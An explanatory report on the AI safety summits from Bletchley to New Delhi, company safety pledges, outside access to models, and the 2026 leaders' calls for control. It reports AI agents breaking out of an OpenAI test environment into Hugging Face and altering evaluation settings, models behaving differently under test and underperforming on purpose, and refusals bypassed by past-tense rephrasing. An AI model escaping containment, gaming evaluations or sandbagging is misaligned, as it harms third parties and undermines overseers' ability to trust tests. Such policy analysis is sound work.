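# International meetings on frontier AI safety and researchers' access to advanced models

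## What are AI safety summits for, and why does access to models matter?

AI safety summits are international meetings at which governments, joined by AI companies and researchers, try to agree on how to handle the risks of the most capable AI models. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a further meeting outside the series, which produced a declaration called the Paris Call. Nearly all the promises that governments and companies have made at these meetings are voluntary. They are more valuable if outsiders can check that they are kept, which requires letting those outsiders examine the models. Access to models has therefore become a demand at the meetings and a separate subject of dispute.

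The AI safety summits began with fairly clear aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, lists them as putting the science of AI risk on a firmer footing, giving companies a venue to present and improve their safety policies, and building cooperation on risks that cross borders. To build the science, governments commissioned a regular survey of the evidence. The latest edition is Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The meetings had less of a plan. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the format with real early results but calls it "an improvised sequence of summits".

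### Terms and risks

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability existing at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and summarising a contract. Governments adopted much the same definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but added certain narrow systems that could cause harm. The frontier models of 2023 are far behind those of late 2026, but because the definition depends on the highest capability at the time, a promise about frontier models covers new ones without anyone redrafting it.

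Developers train such a model by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, the *weights*, using huge quantities of data until its outputs improve. Nobody can reliably determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, and Bengio and colleagues note that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so developers have to find them by testing. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. *Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a user. They are far from reliable. For example, researchers have got past refusal training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

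A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice build a weapon, the company holds it back until stronger safeguards are in place. At Seoul, companies first promised to publish such frameworks. AGORA, an archive of AI policy texts, keeps a copy of their pledges as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a framework. A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain launched the first at Bletchley, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gave it an initial task of preparing to assess the next generation of models. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for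 AI Standards and Innovation.

Three dangers dominate the agenda:

- **Cyberattack.** Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which serves criminals and hostile states as well as the people defending a network.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model could give someone without expert training the knowledge to make a pathogen or a toxic agent, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out.
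- **Loss of control.** AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of getting it back.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. By late July, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a smaller failure than loss of control as they had defined it, but it made loss of control harder to treat as a remote possibility.

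AI raises many other worries, including bias, privacy and lost jobs. The governments at Bletchley acknowledged some of these, but the summits began with a narrower purpose, and bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD were already working on the wider set.

### Why governments meet at all

A handful of countries build the models that nearly every country uses. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, American developers built almost two-thirds of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers built about a quarter. Hospitals, banks and schools elsewhere run applications on top of a few such models, and a flaw in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Harm may also occur in a country with no authority over the developer. Norway and Sierra Leone, for example, have no frontier developers of their own to regulate. Both signed the Paris Call, whose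 text the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). If a country that does have a frontier developer sets strict rules, the firm may move to a place with looser ones.

Competition is the other reason. Two developers may each be deciding whether to delay a model for a few more months of testing. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other and both models come out safer. If only one delays, the other takes its customers, and a hastily tested model reaches the public anyway. Each therefore does better by not delaying, whatever the other decides, so they test less than both would have preferred. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. When it drives rivals to cut precautions step by step, people in AI policy call it a *race to the bottom*. The same reasoning applies to states that regard AI as a source of economic and military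 strength.

In July 2026, 1,178 AI workers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. According to *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (张, 2026), they wrote that every company and every country is under great competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted a pause to be possible but did not ask for one.

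An agreement to slow down helps only if the parties can see what the others are doing, because each would still gain by quietly breaking it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the letter's signatories, later proposed limits for the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common metric. Rivals could then hold each other to a definite number, but someone would still have to measure it on unreleased models.

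The two-developer story also rests on the assumption that both sides would rather be careful together than reckless together. A government that thinks the risks are exaggerated doesn't face this dilemma, because it simply wants to win. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit of 2025, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Cooperation also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and negotiations that drag on while the technology changes month by month.

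### Treaties, declarations, statements and pledges

The meetings have produced several kinds of text, and news reports tend to call all of them "agreements". The texts differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Type of text | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it, under international law | Other parties have a legal claim and may suspend their own duties or, if the treaty allows, go to a court |
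| Declaration | Nobody in law; those who join it give their political word | Embarrassment and diplomatic cost |
| Chair's statement | Nobody; the host records what participants agreed or discussed | Nothing formal |
| Company pledge | The company, by its own public word | Criticism from the press, customers and governments, but no legal penalty |

None of the meetings has produced a treaty. They typically produce statements worded like the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent in a "context-appropriate" way. A government could do very little without clearly breaching such a statement.

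Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies met without China to discuss testing. The chair's statement from that session is a weaker kind of document than the declaration, but it is much more specific. Participants accepted that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models, both before and after release. However, the statement contains plans and acknowledgements, and nobody signed it as a contract.

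Perhaps the firmest commitment in these texts is the Seoul pledge by an initial sixteen companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, though, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

The Paris Call blurs the categories because both governments and companies signed it, with nine heads of state or government and nine companies on the list. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", which sounds like law, but they set no penalty for non-compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. A legislature can later make a voluntary practice enforceable by writing it into a statute, as a few jurisdictions have begun to do. The statute then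 applies to companies regardless of what they pledged.

### Why checking a promise takes access

To check whether a company has kept the Seoul promise about thresholds, an outsider needs four things: the threshold itself, a measurement of what the model can do with its safeguards off, a measurement of how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker, and a record of what the company decided after seeing the results. The threshold should be in the published safety framework. Anyone with an account can probe the safeguards if the model is on sale and the terms of service permit it. The measurement with safeguards off and the record of the company's decisions are inside the company.

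Bengio and colleagues call this situation an information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how it scored on internal tests, and they disclose only part of this. Outsiders cannot build a comparable model to study instead, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also hold models more capable than any they sell, which the public cannot test. Mills (2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were too unsafe.

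The Seoul commitments do little to close the gap. Companies may withhold information that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company makes that judgment itself. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outside actors take part in assessing risk, but a company could meet this requirement by stating that none do.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Rivals want to know how a leading model works, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring. The terms of access are therefore as contentious as access itself. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they are concerned about trade secrets.

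Access also does not settle whether a model is safe. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, and in experiments some have scored below their true ability. A team that finds no problem may have had too little time or too limited access. A developer's in-house tests have the same weaknesses, and the developer has a product to sell, so these weaknesses are a reason to give outsiders deeper access rather than rely on the company's word.

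### Who is asking, and for what

Government testers, mostly in the safety institutes, want to examine models before release, mainly for dangers to national security and public safety. They can handle sensitive findings, and the governments at Bletchley planned to share results with one another where they could do so securely. The public may learn little from these tests. A government may also want its own country's companies to outcompete foreign rivals, which can conflict with its job of finding problems with those companies' models.

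Independent evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, are organisations outside government and the developers that specialise in testing models and examining how companies manage risk. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations ask for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, along with full editorial control and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered outsiders "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

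The wider scientific community is much larger and less organized, and works mainly in universities and non-profit institutes. These scientists want to choose their own questions and repeat one another's experiments, which a few contracted evaluators working to a company's release schedule cannot do for them. A developer can hardly bring thousands of academics in-house, so they ask instead for permission to probe a model without being banned or sued, for computing power, or for the ability to inspect the weights. The AI Evaluator Forum letter treats such access as a separate need, which the work of evaluators inside companies complements but does not replace.

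Politicians seldom specify which group they mean. After talks in Paris in 2026, Macron said that participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He could have meant assessments by a safety institute, a private evaluator or a university laboratory.

Many scientists want access to advanced models as tools for their own research, rather than to study the models themselves. A virologist working on a vaccine may need a capable model to answer detailed questions about a pathogen, but have no interest in its weights. Safeguards can get in the way, because a filter that stops someone planning to cause harm can also stop the virologist. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a legal blog, identifies the tension between preventing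 misuse and enabling useful science as a key challenge. Some companies respond by offering *vetted access*, in which they check a user's identity and purpose before giving that user access to a restricted model.

A safety researcher may need the same model with its safeguards on, to test whether they work, or may need to observe its internal activity while it runs. The risks also differ, since a vetted biologist could misuse the model's output, while an evaluator with a copy of the weights could have them stolen. A company may therefore open a restricted model to thousands of biologists without letting any outsider test its safety claims.

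## What did the four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi agree?

Each of the first four summits ended in a declaration, and two also produced pledges from AI companies. The number of countries supporting the declarations rose from 28 at Bletchley Park to almost 90 at New Delhi. The wording on dangerous AI became more specific at Seoul, shrank in Paris and was absent at New Delhi.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

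Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. His aim was narrow, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives it as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Sunak invited ministers, company heads and researchers. He also invited China, despite objections from within his own party, arguing that no serious plan for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, and the United States sent Vice-President Kamala Harris.

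In the declaration, the governments attributed the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Alignment* means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They publicly agreed, with China and the United States among them, that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

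The governments agreed on much less about what to do. The text sets out a two-part agenda, which is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. The governments added that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances. They wrote that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. They did not specify who should do the testing or who should see the results, and left those questions to the smaller session on the second day.

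The declaration also covers more than it is known for. Its opening paragraphs discuss housing, employment, education and justice, and the governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The UK government's published list of participants includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

In the months before the summit, Britain pressed leading companies to publish their safety policies, a minister later told the UK Parliament. Publishing them was an early version of what companies would promise at Seoul. On the summit's opening day, the UK government (2023) announced that South Korea would host the next summit, followed by France.

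### The International AI Safety Report

The longest-lasting result of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern neural networks, to lead what it first called a "State of the Science" report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

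Governments and international bodies nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. The writers, more than a hundred for the 2026 edition, decide what goes in. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team describes what models can do, what could go wrong, how well the known precautions work and where experts disagree, but it avoids recommending policies. A government can therefore accept the report without accepting any particular law, which made it easier for rival governments to support.

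At Seoul, ministers welcomed the report and resolved to advance future editions. That support has since weakened. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and the governments at New Delhi did not mention it in their declaration, although it had appeared two weeks earlier. The report's writers depend on developers for much of their evidence about frontier models.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The hosts widened the aim from safety alone to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", which the leaders called interrelated goals. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind took part, along with academic institutes and civil society groups (Jackson, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

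Governments issued three texts at the Seoul summit, all of which appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science. The same governments had met without China at Bletchley to discuss testing. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. China did not sign any of the three texts.

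In their mild declaration, the leaders recognised that developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility, and took note of what the companies had promised. The statement of intent is more practical. Its signatories wanted a network of their safety institutes that might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build evaluations together. Most of these plans carry the qualifier "as appropriate" or "may include".

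The ministers went furthest. Their statement contains the most detailed account of severe risk in any government text from the four summits, and it describes two kinds of dangerous model:

- A model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" matters, because almost any model knows some chemistry. The issue is how much further a group would get with the model than without it.
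- A model with the "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. Capability is what a model can do and propensity is what it tends to do, so a tester has to look for both.

Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe if nobody took steps to reduce them. They would work with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government announced that nations had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' text is softer than that, since someone would still have to write the proposals and governments would then have to adopt them.

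The ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. This gave most of the work to the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The ministers also promised to make AI resources easier for small firms, universities and individuals to obtain, but this meant access to use AI as a tool, not to examine unreleased models.

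### The company commitments at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. As Longterm Wiki points out, they included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, so a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, made commitments there even though the Chinese government made none. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

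AGORA records three outcomes that the companies agreed to pursue, namely managing risk effectively, being accountable for doing so, and being suitably open with outsiders. Beneath these are eight undertakings. Each company promised to:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations as well as its own.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
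3. Describe the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to and including not developing or deploying the model.
5. Keep investing in its ability to assess and reduce risks, and take account of new standards and research.
6. Give named roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the people who carry out this work.
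7. Publish how it is meeting these commitments, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets, and give trusted parties such as its home government more detail.
8. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its risks and in judging whether it follows its own framework.

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish frameworks covering these points. Some met the deadline and others did not.

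The second and fourth undertakings matter most, and both depend on the difference between a severe risk and an intolerable one. Suppose that a model with its safeguards off could guide a novice through most of the steps needed to make a pathogen. The risk is severe, but the company may still release the model if it judges that filters and refusal training reduce the danger enough. If it finds that users can easily get past the filters, it must improve them or hold the model back. The decision therefore depends on how well the company measures its own safeguards, and a company that overestimates them could release a dangerous model without breaking the pledge.

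The promise covers development as well as deployment, which matters because a company might do harm with a model it never releases, or have the weights stolen. Taken literally, the promise requires a company to stop training a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below the company's threshold. However, the companies also wrote that their approaches might change as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. A company nearing a threshold could therefore raise it without breaking the promise.

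Governments could have avoided this problem by setting the thresholds themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) quoted a call for agreement on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to the public. The magazine also asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

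### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The organisers named it the AI Action Summit, and safety became one topic alongside jobs, culture, public services and the environment. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also wanted to present France as a place to build AI, and announced €109 billion of planned investment in the country. The European Commission followed with a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

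The declaration is titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed it, including China, France and India. They called for AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", warned against "market concentration" and asked for a "global dialogue" on governance. They also wanted to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't.

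In a short passage on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or models that evade oversight. They neither adopted nor proposed any thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by this meeting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

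Paris created new bodies, mostly for purposes other than frontier AI safety, and a government could join the following three without taking a position on frontier models. The International Energy Agency took charge of an observatory to track AI's energy use. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition on the environmental effects of AI. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) put its membership at 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. A new foundation, Current AI, started with $400 million to support AI in the public interest.

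The United States and Britain refused to sign and gave nearly opposite reasons. Vance came closest to explaining the American refusal in his speech to the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology firms. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Three days after the summit, in keeping with that concern about security, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

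Britain's stated reason for not signing in 2025 looks weaker because in 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about global governance and nothing specific about national security. The public explanation does not make clear whether the government had changed its mind about what such texts are for or had not wanted to sign without the United States in 2025.

### New Delhi, February 2026

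India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its government called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and wanted to spread the benefits of AI to countries that had so far played little part in building it. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, with over 20 heads of state or government and the chief executives of several frontier developers. An accompanying trade show had more than 300 exhibitors. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours. Time judged that the summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a venue for diplomacy.

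The official text, as reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, which the organisers called chakras:

- developing people's skills
- widening access to AI for social empowerment
- making AI systems trustworthy
- making them energy-efficient
- using AI in science
- "democratizing" AI resources, which means making them affordable and available to every country
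- using AI for economic growth and social good

Each theme has a voluntary product, such as a charter on spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions or a playbook on training workers. The governments mostly "take note of" these products, which is diplomatic wording for acknowledging something without promising to use it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

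At Bletchley in 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi in 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and dropping the urgency. To improve trust, they pointed to technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A tester in a small country could find it useful, but it gives nobody a right to test a particular model.

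The United States and China both endorsed the text, which had not happened in Paris. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed it too. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. The latest official figure, in New India Samachar's issue of 16–31 March 2026, is also 91. It includes a few organisations, such as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the number of countries is slightly lower.

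The number of endorsements suggests that the declaration required little of anyone. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and the United States endorsed the declaration anyway. Time reported that China was almost absent from the summit, which took place during the week of the Chinese New Year. India also joined a group on AI that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, a move that Fortune (2026) read as a sign of warmer relations with Washington. The American government was thus willing to cooperate on AI with partners it chose, but not to accept rules from a body open to all countries.

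Companies separately made two pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the participants, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

Under one commitment, companies will analyse how people use AI and publish the figures, with users' identities removed and individual cases combined into totals. The Indian technology ministry wanted evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. An economist could learn from such figures which occupations are adopting AI fastest. But companies hold the underlying records and decide how to group them, so outsiders have to trust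 the totals.

The other promise is to strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. Developers test mostly in English, and a model that gives sound medical advice in English may give poor advice in Marathi. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it. The commitment also has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language that is rare in the training data. Ministers at Seoul had already recognised that testing methods need to allow for linguistic diversity, and the New Delhi pledge made this a task for named companies.

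Neither promise covers what happens when a model proves dangerous. At New Delhi, the companies set no thresholds and did not commit to withholding any model. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments, and the newer pledges do not cancel those. But Time noted that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the coordination that earlier summits had attempted.

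### Was safety dropped, or did the agenda grow with the membership?

The table compares the governments' texts. The Seoul column combines the leaders' and ministers' documents.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk wording** | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of oversight | A brief passage on trust and safety; nothing on catastrophic harm | "Potential security aspects"; neither "risk" nor "safety" appears |
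| **Testing** | Developers have a strong responsibility to test | Governments have a growing role in promoting outside evaluations | No new commitment | Shared tools and benchmarks, for voluntary use |
| **Thresholds** | None | A plan to develop proposals before Paris | None | None |
| **Access** | Developers should be transparent, as the context allows | Institutes may share information about models; universities and small firms should get AI resources | More people and countries should be able to use AI | AI resources should be affordable for all countries |
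| **Follow-up** | A meeting in 2024 and a research network | Threshold proposals and a summit in France | Later international conferences; no deadline for action on safety | Continued cooperation, with no date |

Many people in AI safety conclude that governments dropped the subject. The table and the hosts' conduct support that conclusion. France and India used their summits to attract investment, and a text about catastrophic risk would have been awkward alongside the investment announcements.

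A more generous view is that the summits needed a broader agenda as more countries joined. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. They want skills, affordable computing power and models that work in their own languages, and their leaders have little reason to attend a meeting about thresholds for products developed elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes "a revealing arc" from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI, which India put at the centre. On this view, the later summits' broader appeal was a gain, because rules for a technology used everywhere will eventually need support from more than a few rich countries.

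This explains why governments added new subjects, but not why they removed the old ones. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed at Bletchley and again at Seoul, and their presence did not prevent ministers at Seoul from writing the most detailed safety text of the series. A paragraph on severe risks would have taken nothing away from the seven themes at New Delhi. The summits could also have kept their narrower purpose, because countries that want a broad discussion open to everyone can have it at the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

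American politics probably explains more. The United States signed the 2023 and 2024 texts under President Biden, refused to sign in 2025 under President Trump, and in 2026 endorsed a declaration with no mention of risk. Governments drafted these texts in private, so outsiders cannot tell who removed which words. The host's own priorities must have mattered too, because the Paris text already contained little about safety and the United States still refused to sign it.

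Safety work continued outside the declarations, but with weaker political backing. The institutes kept testing, Bengio's team published a new report, and the Seoul pledges stayed in place. A researcher who wants to remind a government of what it said about outside evaluations has to go back to the Seoul statement, which China never signed and which the United States signed under a previous president.

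The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, announced the dates at the UN dialogue and wants to emphasise the participation of all countries, including developing ones, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government set out its plans in August 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). It chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will be in charge of carrying them out. The budget is about six million Swiss francs, and the government insists that sponsors must have no influence. The second priority could include frontier safety, but the Swiss plans contain no commitment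 to restore the work on thresholds that ministers began at Seoul.

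## How did the AI incidents of summer 2026 change what leaders asked for?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By the end of September, leaders from 20 countries had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for qualified outsiders to have enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to consider creating an international institution to set standards. These demands went well beyond anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. The American government rejected international control and had six companies sign a voluntary accord instead. None of the leaders or companies took on a legal duty.

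### Why the break-in moved governments

An *agent* is a model that works through a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI had given agents a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment meant to isolate them. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the break-in. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and changed the settings of an evaluation.

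Governments had heard such warnings for years, but those were mostly based on experiments and forecasts. This time, a developer's internal test had harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. That made it hard for ministers to treat internal testing as a developer's private matter.

The break-in also exposed a gap in what governments had been asking for. They had pressed for more testing since Bletchley, but the break-in happened during a test. A law requiring developers to test every model before release would not have prevented it, and might lead to more tests like this one. The outcome depended on how well OpenAI had sealed off the agents, whether anybody was watching them, and how soon people outside the company found out. Rules on those points have to apply while a model is still inside the company.

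The main texts that followed have little binding force:

| Text | Who backed it | Who is bound, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies | Nobody. The staff asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders at its launch | Nobody in law. The leaders asked companies, governments and UN members to act |
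| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump and six American companies | The six companies, by their word alone, to internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | A summit co-hosted by Barbados and the UN | Nobody. Governments, firms and foundations should invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries |
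| Dumfries House Principles, December | Developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | The companies, apparently by their word alone, to ten general principles |

### Evian and the AI workers' letter

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed AI at their summit in Evian, France, in June. The summit took place weeks before the break-in, so it shows only where they stood beforehand. G7 leaders issue joint statements, which have no legal force. Only two of the seven countries, Canada and Germany, backed the Call for Control when it appeared in September.

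On 28 July, AI company staff published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Their concern, which differed from the one that dominated the autumn, was the speed at which AI systems build their successors. An evaluation can show that a particular model is dangerous, but it does not limit that speed. If AI development becomes fast enough, each evaluation will be out of date before anyone has acted on it.

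The letter is influential because its signatories work inside the companies and know more about unreleased models than ministers do. They did not promise to stop their own work, and their employers did not sign the letter.

### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The appeal called for keeping the most advanced models under human control and had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counts 21 countries. But the launch list includes both the president and the prime minister of Finland, as well as Ursula von der Leyen for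 the European Commission, so the 22 leaders represent 20 countries. Leaders of other countries can still add their names.

The full text is on the Finnish president's website as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders did not mention OpenAI by name. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They then made a separate request to each of three groups:

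- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which should include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
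- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" tests, which is an odd word to use because a company can drop its own rule when a rival gets ahead. Only a legislature or a regulator can prevent that. The leaders who signed could propose laws requiring the tests in their own countries, but they did not promise to in this text.

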